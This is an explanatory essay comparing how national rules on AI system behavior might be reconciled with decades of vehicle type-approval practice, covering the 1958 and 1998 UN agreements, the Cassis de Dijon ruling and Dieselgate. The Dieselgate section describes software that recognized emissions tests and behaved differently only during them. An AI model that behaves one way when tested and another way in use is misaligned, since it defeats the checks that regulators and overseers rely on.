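# Reconciling national rules on AI behavior: what vehicle regulation shows

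## Rules on what an AI system does, and four ways to reconcile them

Companies tend to offer their AI systems in many countries at once, while each country writes its own law on what such a system may do or say. To reconcile laws that differ, governments can agree on a rule or accept one another's approvals, and a company can change its product. Vehicle makers and regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s, and for automated driving they must now settle how a machine should behave as well as how to build it.

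A request for a map that includes Kashmir shows the difficulty. India and Pakistan both claim the region, and each holds part of it. India's *Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1961* makes it an offence to publish a map of the country that differs from those of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, punishable by up to six months in prison, a fine, or both. India's official maps have always shown the whole of the former princely state as Indian, including the parts under Pakistani and Chinese control, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Pakistan's *Surveying and Mapping (Amendment) Act, 2020* bans any "incorrect and unofficial" map of Pakistan, printed or digital, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, a fine of five million rupees, or both. Pakistan's official map, which Prime Minister Imran Khan unveiled in August 2020, shows Indian-held Kashmir as Pakistani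 territory, according to Business Recorder's *Person could face hefty fine, five years in jail*.

So the map that Pakistan prescribes is an offence in India, and vice versa. The Indian Act does not settle whether an AI system that draws a map for a single user has "published" it. Pakistan's wording is broader and covers displaying and using a map.

Google faced this problem with its online maps before it arose with chatbots. The maps showed Kashmir as fully Indian to users in India, but showed users elsewhere, including in Pakistan, a dotted line marking a disputed border, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Google Maps marks Kashmir's outlines as disputed when seen from outside India* (2020). Google said its local versions follow local legislation, according to National Herald's *Now Kashmir marked 'disputed' on Google Maps for people outside India*. That report came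 out months before Pakistan's new map, which doesn't allow for a dotted line either.

### Behavior, design and process

Both map laws are behavioral rules, which are legal requirements on what a system does or says in use. Design rules cover how a company builds the system, and process rules cover how the company manages it, including what files it keeps, which risks it reviews, and whom it puts in charge. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mixes all three. The European Commission's 2021 draft, which Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) analyzed in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, included a behavioral rule that people be told they are talking to a chatbot, a design rule that training data be representative, and process rules that required a risk management system and technical documentation. The final Act leans heavily toward process, and Crum (2025) calls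 it "very procedural" in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*.

Process, design and behavioral rules conflict in different ways. A company can usually satisfy two process rules by following both, though this means more paperwork. Design rules sometimes conflict. The draft Act required high-risk systems to take account of the geographical setting of their use, and Siegmann and Anderljung noted that a strict reading could mean training a system for the EU on EU data alone. If a second jurisdiction adopted the same clause for its own data, no single model could satisfy both. Behavioral rules conflict most directly, since a user who asks for a map gets only one, and it may not satisfy both rules.

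### The four ways

Governments can harmonize by adopting a common rule. Or they can keep their own rules and authorities and practice mutual recognition, under which one jurisdiction accepts a product or a check approved under another's authority without repeating the check. Countries do this when they accept each other's type approvals, the certificates that public authorities give to vehicle types before sale. Where the rules differ, recognition often depends on a finding of equivalence, which means that the two rules give the same level of protection.

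The remaining two ways are open to the deployer, which here means a company that offers an AI system to users in several countries (the EU AI Act uses the word more narrowly). It can make regional variants, which behave differently depending on where people use them, as Google does with its maps of Kashmir. Or it can adopt the strictest common behavior, a single worldwide behavior that satisfies every jurisdiction's rule.

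The four ways to reconcile rules on AI behavior differ in whose law decides what a given user sees. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) treats harmonization, overlap and interoperability as names for one idea, simplifying a crowded landscape of rules, which is too coarse for behavioral rules. A little set notation makes the differences clear.

For a given request, let P₁ be the set of behaviors that country 1's law permits, P₂ the set that country 2's law permits, and so on up to Pₙ. A uniform product's behavior must lie in the overlap of all these sets, P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ. A company with regional variants needs only one permitted behavior per country. Harmonization replaces the separate sets with a single one. Mutual recognition enlarges them. If country 1 accepts whatever country 2 has approved, a product may enter country 1 if its behavior is in P₁ or P₂.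 Where the two countries already have the same rule, recognition doesn't enlarge the set and only removes the need for a second check.

The set of behaviors allowed in every country can be smaller than the set allowed in any one of them. If country 1 forbids only behavior A and country 2 forbids only behavior B, a product that behaves the same way in both must avoid A and B, which is more than either law requires.

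The set of behaviors that both countries allow can also be empty, though prohibitions alone cannot make it so. Neither map law obliges anyone to draw a map, so a system that declines every request for a map of Kashmir breaks neither. Refusal satisfies any number of prohibitions, but it makes the product useless. Suppose, however, that Pakistan also required every mapping service to show its official map on request. Refusing would then break Pakistan's law, and showing the map would still break India's. When one country requires what another forbids, no uniform product can comply with both, so the deployer can either make variants or leave one of the markets.

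### What uniformity costs

Even where the rules overlap, a company may not want to stay within the overlap everywhere. For example, a company might sell in three markets. Market 3 permits only a strict behavior. Markets 1 and 2 also permit that behavior, and each permits a looser one that the other does not. Applying market 3's rule would cost the company 2 million a year in market 1 and 5 million in market 2, perhaps in lost sales. Each version beyond the first costs 3 million a year to build, test and maintain.

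| Arrangement | Cost of the strict rule (millions) | Cost of extra versions (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version everywhere | 2 + 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Three versions | 0 | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| Markets 1 and 3 share, market 2 has its own | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Markets 2 and 3 share, market 1 has its own | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The cheapest arrangement is a mixed one. The company compares the cost of following the strict rule with the cost of making one more version for each market. The strict rule is cheaper in market 1 (2 million against 3 million), but an extra version is cheaper in market 2 (3 million against 5 million). If an extra version cost less than 2 million, the company would make three versions; if it cost more than 5 million, the company would make only one. Much of the argument about whether strict laws spread abroad is about the cost of an extra version, which can be very low for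 software.

### Cassis de Dijon

Mutual recognition in EU law goes back to a dispute over blackcurrant liqueur. In September 1976 Rewe-Zentral AG, an importer in Cologne, asked the German spirits monopoly for permission to import Cassis de Dijon from France. The monopoly replied that Rewe needed no permission to import the liqueur but could not sell it in Germany, because it contained 15 to 20% alcohol and German rules required at least 25% for fruit liqueurs. There was no common European rule. The Commission proposed one in December 1976, but the Council of member governments had not approved it when the case reached the European Court of Justice.

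A German court had asked whether such a minimum amounted to a restriction on imports, which the treaty forbade. The European Court of Justice held in *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979) that it did. The Court accepted that, in the absence of common rules, a state may keep a rule that hinders trade if the rule is necessary for a purpose such as public health, tax supervision, fair trading or consumer protection. Germany relied on two of these purposes. Its government argued that weak drinks induce a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones. The Court answered that German consumers could already buy a wide range of weak drinks and drank much of their strong liquor diluted. The government also argued that a producer who used less of the heavily taxed alcohol gained an unfair advantage. The Court found that a label stating the origin and alcohol content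 would be enough to address this. It concluded that there was "no valid reason" to keep out a drink lawfully made and sold in another member state.

Lawyers later named the principle mutual recognition. It is a presumption, so an importing state can still refuse a product by showing that it fails a legitimate public requirement.

Germany had warned the Court that this would let the rules of the least demanding state govern in all the others, so that a single state could in effect legislate for the whole Community without the others' consent or even their knowledge. In the set notation, each country's permitted set grows to the union of everyone's. The Court answered that a label protects the buyer well enough, without saying that the prediction was wrong. That answer is persuasive for liqueur, since the person who drinks it can read the bottle. But a label on the product doesn't protect a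 pedestrian in front of a badly driven car, or someone who appears in a picture that another person's AI system has altered, because neither of them sees it.

### Pressure downward, pressure upward

Rules can weaken through agreement. If governments want a common rule and each can hold out, they may settle on the lowest common denominator, a text that the least demanding participant will accept. Approval shopping is a different failure and can happen even under a strict text. Where one authority's approval counts in other countries, applicants have reason to choose the authority they expect to be most lenient, perhaps because its examiners read the same words more generously. Faveri and colleagues call this "regulatory venue shopping" and hope that more consistent rules will prevent it. Consistent wording is probably not enough, because the authorities would also have to apply it alike. In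 1979 Germany feared something closer to shopping than to a weak agreement. It feared that producers would follow the laxest law and that the other states' minimums would lapse without a vote.

According to a well-known argument, trade can have the opposite effect. The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that a large, rich market with strict rules can lead producers, and then other governments, to adopt its standard. He called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car emissions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the EU in a 2012 paper and a later book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. By Crum's summary, the effect requires a regulator with the capacity and inclination to set high standards, as well as a large market. Producers must also find it hard to take their business elsewhere ("inelasticity") and hard or expensive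 to separate what they supply to the EU from what they supply to everyone else ("non-divisibility"). In the cost example, the effect reaches market 1 but not market 2. Users in market 1 live under market 3's rule although their own legislature never passed it.

Some evidence supports this. Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer (2012), whom Siegmann and Anderljung cite, found that countries with more imports and more transnational companies were likelier to have strict car emission standards. Another study Siegmann and Anderljung cite found that, after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere. Both findings concern rules that nest, as when a car clean enough for the strict market is also legal in the lax one. The map laws do not nest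 because they differ in what they require rather than in how strict they are, so there is no stricter standard for other countries to adopt.

### A 2022 forecast for AI, and what followed

Siegmann and Anderljung turned Bradford's account into a forecast for AI while the EU AI Act was still a draft. As they set it out, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU at all and then whether to sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too. Five conditions make one worldwide product more likely:

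- The EU market is large, in absolute terms and relative to other markets, and a few multinational firms supply it.
- The EU's rule is stricter than other rules on at least some dimension.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to punish breaches.
- Demand and supply, inside and outside the EU, react little to the changes in price and quality that compliance brings.
- Keeping two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

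The second decision comes down to an inequality about the company's business outside the EU. One product wins if

R − V > R′ − V′ − F − D

where R is revenue from the EU-compliant product and V the running cost of compliance. R′ and V′ are the same quantities for a separate, non-compliant product, F is the fixed cost of making that separate product meet other countries' rules, and D is the cost of duplicated work.

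The cost of D depends on how early in development the two versions have to split. If a rule requires different training data, they split early, and the company may have to train and maintain two models. A late split costs almost nothing if the rule only requires a line of text in the interface. The paper's example of a late split is Tesla, which used a software update to cut back the functions of its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe, to comply with revised rules, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

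The forecast therefore predicted a stronger effect for rules on design and process than for rules on behavior. It predicted worldwide compliance for some high-risk systems, such as medical devices, and for duties such as risk management, record-keeping and robustness. It predicted a weak effect for the chatbot notice, unless customers came to see the notice as a sign of honesty. The forecast explicitly assumed, for simplicity, that whatever complies with EU law complies everywhere, and it included the caveat that incompatible rules elsewhere would undermine the effect.

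The boldest part of the forecast is still untested. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* reports that amendments, then awaiting formal adoption, would delay them until December 2027.

The evidence is better on the first decision, whether to stay. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI is the research institute where Anderljung was head of policy in 2022. Of the releases, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta held back or delayed about 26% of its releases in the EU. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the dataset's 68 cases of delay or non-release mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It found no strong evidence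 that the AI Act had caused any, though the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

So a strict law in a large market did sometimes keep models out of that market, a possibility that Siegmann and Anderljung had allowed for. These absences grew rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 GovAI found none among publicly released models. This is consistent with one worldwide product but does not establish it, because the dataset records when a model arrived, and a model that arrives everywhere on the same day can still behave differently from place to place.

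A company can also propose a separate version for one market and still be unable to launch it. In June 2026 Apple said that it could not launch Siri AI, its redesigned assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) reports that Apple had proposed an EU-specific version to comply with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and said that the Commission had accepted none of its suggestions. This is Apple's account, but even if a company can create a separate version cheaply and late in development, that version is of little use until the regulator agrees that it is lawful.

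Few other governments have copied the AI Act. CEPA, a Washington think tank, singles out Peru and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks; an earlier Canadian bill had already died when Parliament was prorogued. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, attributes the Act's weaker influence partly to governments that now want their own models, trained on their own languages and cultures. Crum expects regulators to borrow from one another piecemeal. These are arguments more than measurements, and the Act is young, but the 2022 forecast about other governments copying it looks too confident so far.

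### Why cars

Cars are a useful comparison because governments and makers have tried all four ways on them, over decades and largely in public. Governments have written common vehicle rules at a United Nations forum in Geneva, and some accept one another's approvals while others refuse to. Makers have built variants for single markets, and have also built cars to the toughest standard and sold them everywhere. For most of that time the rules covered equipment such as lamps and brakes. An automated driving system, which is hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, must also follow rules on conduct, such as giving way and keeping to the local speed limit. Cars also endanger people who never chose to buy them, so regulators cannot rely on a label, as they could in the liqueur case. The comparison is imperfect, most obviously because countries broadly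 agree that fewer people should die on the roads, whereas India and Pakistan do not agree on what a correct map would show.

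## The 1958 Agreement: one approval accepted in many countries

The 1958 Agreement is the United Nations treaty under which countries accept one another's type approvals for vehicles and vehicle parts. Governments first agree on a common technical rule, and those that adopt it then accept each other's checks against it. This combines two of the four ways of reconciling rules. The United Nations counted 60 parties to the treaty in early 2026, including the EU.

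### From Rome to Geneva

The forum that writes the rules is older than the treaty. In February 1953, officials from nine governments held the first session of a new working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its full name has been the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations since 2000, but its old label, WP.29, is still used. According to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2000), the working party's early concerns included whether a motor vehicle should have one or two red lights at the rear.

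In 1956 West Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands agreed in Rome, by an exchange of letters, on common requirements for headlamps with an asymmetrical dipped beam, which reaches farther along the driver's own side of the road than toward oncoming traffic. In March 1958 West Germany proposed a similar but general treaty covering all kinds of vehicle equipment and parts. The Agreement is dated 20 March 1958 and took effect in June 1959, and the headlamp rule became its first regulation. One motive was safety and another was trade, because Europe was still rebuilding and differing national vehicle rules hindered cross-border commerce.

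For decades the members were all European. A 1995 revision was meant to attract countries from outside Europe, according to OICA's *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide by the international carmakers' association. Japan joined in 1998 and Australia in 2000. The revision now in force dates from 14 September 2017. There were 110 regulations in 2000, and GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, listed 184 in 2026. At first the treaty covered only parts and systems, such as lamps and brakes. Since July 2018 members have also been able to recognize approvals of whole vehicles, as UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019) explains.

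### One headlamp, step by step

Suppose that a company has designed a new headlamp and wants to sell it in thirty countries that apply the UN headlamp regulation.

A lamp maker applies to the approval authority of one country in the agreement, say the Netherlands. The revised treaty text (United Nations, 2016) allows only one application for a given type, in only one country. The maker submits drawings, a detailed description and as many sample lamps as the tests need.

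A laboratory or inspection body designated by the authority, called a technical service, then tests the lamp. The authority can also do this work itself. The technical service runs the tests in its own laboratory or supervises them in the maker's. When a type has several variants, the authority picks the one most likely to fail, so that a pass covers the rest. The treaty requires technical services to be free from the influence of interested parties, and assessors must review the services' competence at least every three years. Several countries may designate the same laboratory.

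A good sample does not prove that lamps made later will also be good, so the Dutch authority must verify that the factory has adequate controls before it approves the type. It can inspect the factory, ask another member's authority to do so, or accept a certificate under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management.

If the lamp passes, the authority issues a numbered approval. The treaty's example is `E4*58R00/00*0004*02`. E4 stands for the Netherlands, 58R for UN Regulation 58, and the zeros after it for the original version of that regulation. The 0004 means this is the fourth approval the Netherlands issued under the regulation, and the 02 means the authority has extended it twice.

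The lamp carries an E-mark, which *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* describes as a circle containing a capital E and the number of the country that granted the approval. Germany is 1, France 2, Italy 3 and the Netherlands 4. The mark shows a customs officer which country approved the lamp, but not where it was made.

The other twenty-nine countries must let the lamp onto their markets. Article 3 of the treaty forbids them to require further testing, documentation, certification or marking. This works even between countries that disagree about other arrangements. Britain has left the EU, but approvals its authority issues under UN regulations still count toward whole-vehicle approval in the EU, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *UNECE Type Approval*.

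Members do not always keep to Article 3. In March 2021 ETRTO, a tyre industry body, complained to WP.29 that several countries were demanding extra documents for tyres that other members had already approved (*1958 Agreement*, 2021). In the discussion that followed, representatives of carmakers, parts suppliers and motorcycle makers supported the complaint but had not met the same difficulty, which suggests that the problem was limited. WP.29 restated the duty in Article 3 and asked members to report obstacles.

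After granting the approval, the Dutch authority must review the maker's production controls at least once every three years. Its inspectors may pick lamps at random for testing in the maker's laboratory, and if the results look doubtful, they send samples to the technical service. If the maker changes the design, it must go back to the same authority, which decides whether the change needs new tests.

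### What a member owes

Joining the treaty commits a country to very little, because a new member can decline some or all of the regulations. Cambodia and Mongolia both joined in 2026. Cambodia declared in February that it would not be bound by any regulation until further notice, according to the United Nations' *Cambodia* (2026). Mongolia made no such declaration in April, so every regulation took effect there on 28 June, according to the United Nations' *Mongolia* (2026). Others have picked from the list, as Bulgaria did in 1999 when it named 21 regulations, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

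Once a country chooses to "apply" a regulation, it must accept every valid approval that another member grants under the latest version. It may keep its own national rule alongside. OICA notes that the country may also accept parts built to another standard, such as the American one, or impose no requirement at all. But it cannot impose different requirements on a product that has a UN approval. A country that relies on self-certification, where the maker declares that its product complies, can take part on the same terms. A country can stop applying a regulation after giving a year's notice.

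Let R be the set of products that meet a UN regulation, and P₁ and P₂ the sets that two countries' own laws permit. If both countries apply the regulation, the first permits P₁ ∪ R and the second permits P₂ ∪ R. Both sets contain R, so a product built to the regulation is legal in both countries, however much their own laws differ.

The 1958 Agreement is safer than the rule in the Cassis de Dijon case, because a country only has to admit products that meet a regulation it has chosen to apply. This largely removes the danger that the laxest national law will become the standard everywhere, though some authorities may still apply the shared regulation more leniently than others.

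### Votes, exits and exemptions

A new regulation needs the votes of four-fifths of the members present and voting, and at least half of all members must take part. OICA records that the threshold was two-thirds before the latest revision. After the vote, members have six months to object. If more than one-fifth object, the regulation fails for everyone. Otherwise, it takes effect for all members except those that objected.

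With 60 members, 24 votes out of 30 could establish a regulation, and 13 objections could then defeat it. The EU casts the votes of its 27 member states, so it can block any new regulation alone.

For amendments, however, only members that apply the regulation vote. An amendment that is not blocked within the six months binds all of them, including any that objected. A country that does not accept the change has to give notice and stop applying the entire regulation.

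The four-fifths threshold gives reluctant governments a good deal of leverage, which could lead to weak rules, but several features of the treaty reduce that pressure. A government that dislikes a new regulation can decline to apply it, so it has less reason to water it down for those that want it. Since 2017, members may also keep granting approvals under older versions of a regulation, which suits countries that find the newest one too expensive. Other members need only accept approvals under the latest version. The rule for whole vehicles goes further by allowing several levels of strictness, though members need only accept approvals at the highest level.

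The 2017 revision also added a route for new technology. A regulation may contain a requirement that a better product cannot meet, because its drafters had an older design in mind. In that case the maker can ask one country for an exemption, and the process runs as follows:

1. The country may grant a provisional approval for its own territory. Other members may accept it but need not.
2. The country sends the members' committee its reasons and test results, which must show that the product is at least as safe and clean as the requirement would have made it. This is a finding of equivalence.
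3. The committee votes, again by four-fifths. Members then have a month to object, and more than one-fifth can block the exemption.
4. If it goes through, all members that apply the regulation must accept the exempted product, except those that have declined.
5. The country must promptly propose an amendment to the regulation, so that the product can later obtain an ordinary approval. Any time limit on the exemption must be at least three years.

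If the committee refuses, the country may withdraw its provisional approval, but the maker gets six months' notice. EU law has a similar route in Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, and the case of Tesla's driver assistance depends on that article.

### When a product turns out not to comply

Suppose inspectors in Sweden find lamps with the Dutch E-mark that dazzle oncoming drivers, contrary to the regulation. Sweden must notify the Dutch authority, which has to get the fault corrected and inform all other members. In the meantime, Sweden may ban the sale and use of the lamps on its territory after considering how serious the risk is. If the fault remains after three months, the Dutch authority must suspend or withdraw the approval. The authority can extend this deadline by another three months unless a member that applies the regulation objects.

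Sweden can therefore protect its own roads, but only the Netherlands can cancel the approval. The treaty depends on the same authority to decide whether the lamp complies and to admit later if that decision was wrong.

The two countries may also disagree about what the regulation means. An authority is supposed to consult the others before granting an approval that raises a significant question of interpretation, and to give them fourteen days to reply. If a dispute arises after the approval, the countries negotiate, and then an expert group under WP.29 tries to settle the meaning or proposes an amendment. Binding arbitration is available only for disputes about the treaty itself, and a country can opt out of it when it joins, as Belgium did in 1959.

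### The diesel scandal

The best-known failure of type approval in Europe came to light in the United States. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation to the Volkswagen group, which had fitted some of its diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health. The software was in 11 million vehicles, 8.5 million of them in Europe, according to *Type Approval Authorities' EMIS hearings* (2016), a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

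These cars were approved under EU law rather than directly under the 1958 Agreement, but the principle is the same. One of the 28 national authorities at the time approved a type of car, and every other member state had to accept that approval. The two systems also share many requirements, because the EU has replaced many of its own vehicle directives with references to UN regulations.

Both American and EU law prohibited such software, known as a defeat device. It was easy to make because the test, the New European Driving Cycle, was a predictable laboratory routine with set speeds, a set length and a narrow range of temperatures. Software that monitored these conditions could recognize the test fairly reliably.

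*Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) presents the findings of a European Parliament committee of inquiry. The committee found that other makers had used subtler methods. Some cars weakened their emission controls outside a "thermal window" close to the test temperatures, and others did so after about as many minutes as the test lasted. Makers defended this under a legal exception for protecting the engine, but Gieseke and Gerbrandy thought the technology rarely justified using it. In a French screening campaign, only 4 of 52 vehicles met their limit outside the laboratory. The Dutch authority found unusual behavior in 16 of the 30 vehicles it examined, and a possible defeat device in one, a Volkswagen.

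The scandal is relevant to behavioral rules because EU law required cars to meet the limits in normal use, but the authorities checked them only in the laboratory. This gap hardly matters for a headlamp, which cannot detect a test and so shines on the road much as it did in the laboratory. Type approval relies on every product behaving this consistently, but software can detect a test and change how the product behaves during it.

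Experts told the inquiry that checking a car's software for hidden functions before approval was impractical because the code was too complex. Unlike truck makers, carmakers did not even have to disclose their emission control strategies.

### Did makers choose lenient authorities?

More than one member state had approved the Volkswagen cars. None of their authorities found the defeat device, and no authority or technical service in the EU had ever used a type-approval test other than the standard cycle.

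Gieseke and Gerbrandy concluded that makers were in principle free to engage in approval shopping, which means going to the authority with the most flexible reading of the rules and the lowest fees. Authorities interpreted the same rules differently, and their expertise and budgets varied a great deal. An authority that refused an application had to notify the others, but member states did not agree on whether the maker could then apply elsewhere.

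The evidence that makers shopped around for an approval authority comes largely from testimony. Witnesses said that many companies chose an authority for reasons of geography or history, while others considered its speed, its fees, the number of tests it required and the languages its staff spoke. A French technical service said that makers might also choose an authority for its flexibility. Refusals were too rare to provide much firmer evidence, because a maker that saw a refusal coming would stop the process.

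The choice of laboratory, or technical service, may have mattered as much as the choice of country. The maker usually picked and paid the technical service, and authorities seldom challenged the choice. Some services belonged partly to carmakers, and some also sold them advice on emission tests. The authorities and technical services denied that this compromised them, and the Commission said it had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest. In the United States, makers pay fees to the EPA, which passes the money to the Treasury, and Congress funds the agency.

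Approval shopping explains the Volkswagen scandal poorly. If every authority ran the same predictable test, Volkswagen had no need to look for a lenient authority. A strict reading of the rules would have helped only if it had led an authority to test the cars differently.

Competition between authorities may still have done harm indirectly. Technical services had a commercial reason not to run extra tests, which cost money and could put their relationship with a maker at risk. An authority that demanded such tests could expect to lose applicants to its neighbors. If every authority reasons this way, they all do the minimum, and a maker gains little by choosing between them. So the absence of a strict authority does not show that competition was harmless. The inquiry's evidence is consistent with this explanation, but it is equally consistent with the explanation that authorities lacked staff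 and never suspected fraud.

Recognition made the damage larger in either case. One authority's approval allowed the cars to be sold in 28 countries, and only that authority could effectively withdraw it. By March 2017, according to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, no member state had withdrawn an approval or penalized a maker over the affair. Germany's authority also alleged that certain Fiat Chrysler models contained a prohibited defeat device. Italy, which had approved them, disagreed, and the two countries went into mediation.

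The EPA, by contrast, tested cars after sale. It borrowed vehicles from private owners, some chosen at random and others because it had reason to suspect them, and checked whether they were still clean after years of use. Some EU member states had never tested a car this way.

### A weaker limit for the new test

The remedy for a predictable test was to measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. Work on such a test had begun in January 2011. Governments then negotiated over how strict it should be, and the result is close to what the least demanding of them wanted.

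The legal limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer. The Commission proposed to let cars exceed this by some margin in the road test, but eleven member states, including Italy, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, strongly opposed its figures as too demanding. On 28 October 2015, less than six weeks after the EPA's notice, a committee of national officials agreed to allow 2.1 times the limit, or 168 milligrams. This was to fall to 1.5 times the limit, or 120 milligrams, for new types of car in 2020. Part of the margin allowed for measurement error. But independent tests had already found cars that stayed below 1.5 times the limit, and some that stayed below the limit itself, so Gieseke and Gerbrandy saw no technical justification for so much leniency.

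A road test makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out. Witnesses suggested that a car might still detect the test, for instance from the back pressure the equipment creates in the exhaust or from being driven with the trunk open.

### Regulation 2018/858

In April 2017 European Commissioner Karmenu Vella told the European Parliament (2017) that the approval system "was not fit for purpose". The Commission had been working on a reform since 2010 and published its proposal in January 2016. EUbusiness' *After Dieselgate* (2018) reports that Parliament voted for the new law in April 2018. It became Regulation (EU) 2018/858.

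The regulation left the granting of approvals to national authorities but put them under supervision. The main changes, as the European Court of Auditors and EUbusiness' *Dieselgate* describe them, answer the weaknesses that the scandal exposed:

| Before | Under Regulation 2018/858 |
|---|---|
| No EU body supervised the national authorities | The Commission can review their work |
| Only the granting authority could effectively withdraw an approval | The Commission can also suspend or withdraw it |
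| The Commission relied on member states to find violations | The Commission can test vehicles itself and penalize makers |
| Some member states never tested cars already in use | Each must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, and a fifth of the checks must include emissions |

The Commission can also order a recall across the whole Union, where in 2015 it could only urge national authorities to act.

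The minimum number of checks is small. A country that registers three million new vehicles a year would have to check 75 and test emissions in 15 of those. But all cars of a type normally run the same software, so checking one well-chosen car can reveal a fault in hundreds of thousands.

There is little evidence so far on how well the reform has worked. The European Court of Auditors described the changes in 2019 but did not assess whether they had solved the problem. It warned that the quality of the new checks on cars in use would depend on the member states, that makers might find ways around the new tests, and that high costs might limit testing by independent bodies, according to *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain*.

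The member states should have provided better information. *Article 90 Reporting* (2020), a clause of the regulation, required each of them to tell the Commission by September 2025 how it was applying the new procedures. The Commission was to use these reports to evaluate the law a year later. In May 2026 Peter Teffer, a journalist at the Dutch outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for all of them. It released three, including Finland's and Latvia's, and Teffer (2026) noted that only three member states had reported. The other 24 may still be checking cars, but they neglected the easiest of their new duties and left the Commission with little national reporting on which to base its evaluation.

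The 1958 Agreement has no counterpart to the Commission's new powers, but its members have made smaller changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in March 2026 they adopted a stricter standard for technical services that audit companies' management systems, because UN regulations increasingly call for such audits. Authorities' conduct remains a concern. A paper submitted to WP.29 and summarized by GlobalAutoRegs examined approvals for goods vehicles under eight UN regulations. It reports that authorities had issued some of them to organizations that were neither vehicle makers nor their representatives, and it proposes that WP.29 declare the practice unacceptable.

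## The United States and the 1998 Agreement: common rules without recognition

The United States helps write vehicle rules at WP.29 but has never joined the 1958 Agreement. It is instead a party to the 1998 Agreement, whose members agree on common rules but do not have to recognize one another's approvals. The treaty's record gives some idea of what common rules achieve without recognition.

### Self-certification

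In the United States, a carmaker certifies that every vehicle it sells complies with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues. No public authority approves a car's safety before it goes on sale, and the maker chooses its own tests. NHTSA later buys some cars and tests them, and a maker whose car fails has to recall it and may have to pay a fine.

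Self-certification affects how NHTSA must write a rule. Under type approval, the authority can settle what an unclear phrase means while the car is still in the laboratory. A maker that certifies its own cars has no examiner, so it must be able to predict from the text alone what result NHTSA will get. American law therefore requires safety standards to be objective, as well as practicable and necessary for safety.

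The 1958 Agreement originally worked through approvals, which the United States had no authority to issue for vehicle safety. The present text lets self-certifying countries take part, but two difficulties remain. The United States would have to accept a Dutch approval, for example, in place of the maker's certification to American standards. It would also have to apply any UN regulation it adopted unchanged. But according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024), the agency has to weigh the safety evidence itself and consider whether a standard suits each type of vehicle. It cannot substitute a vote in Geneva for that assessment. The United States could join and decline every regulation, as Cambodia did, but it would gain little.

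### A treaty with a duty to consider

The United States, the European Community and Japan led the negotiation of the second treaty, and on 25 June 1998 the United States became the first to sign it. It took effect in August 2000. A European Commission (1999) proposal called it the "Parallel Agreement" because it operates alongside the 1958 treaty without replacing it.

The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) provides two ways to create a global technical regulation, or GTR. Members can merge existing rules, drawing on UN regulations and on a list of national rules that members have put forward as candidates. Or they can write a rule on a new subject, in which case the working party must also examine its technical and economic feasibility and compare its cost-effectiveness with the alternatives. In both cases,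 the working party sends the members' committee a draft and a report, in which it must explain why it rejected other approaches.

The committee then votes by consensus, which means no member present and voting objects. A single country can block a regulation, but it must explain its objection in writing within sixty days.

A member that votes for a GTR must put it through its own lawmaking process and try to decide quickly. In the United States, that process usually starts with a published proposal or a request for comments. The member may then refuse to adopt the rule, as long as it sends the UN its reasons within sixty days. If it has not decided after a year, it must report on its progress then and every year until it decides. A member that has adopted a GTR may later repeal it after giving notice and reasons.

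The treaty does not require a member to accept a foreign approval or a foreign maker's certificate. A country may unilaterally admit products that meet a GTR without writing the GTR into its own law. In the set notation, a new GTR does not change any country's permitted set. The sets become more alike only as each legislature or agency acts, and a company that sells in two countries still has to show compliance in each.

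| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on a new regulation | Four-fifths of those voting | No objection from anyone voting |
| Duty afterward | Accept approvals, if the country applies the regulation | Start the domestic process, if the country voted in favor |
| Foreign approvals | Binding | No duty to accept |
| Members in 2019 | 56 | 38 |
| Regulations in 2019 | 149 | 20 |

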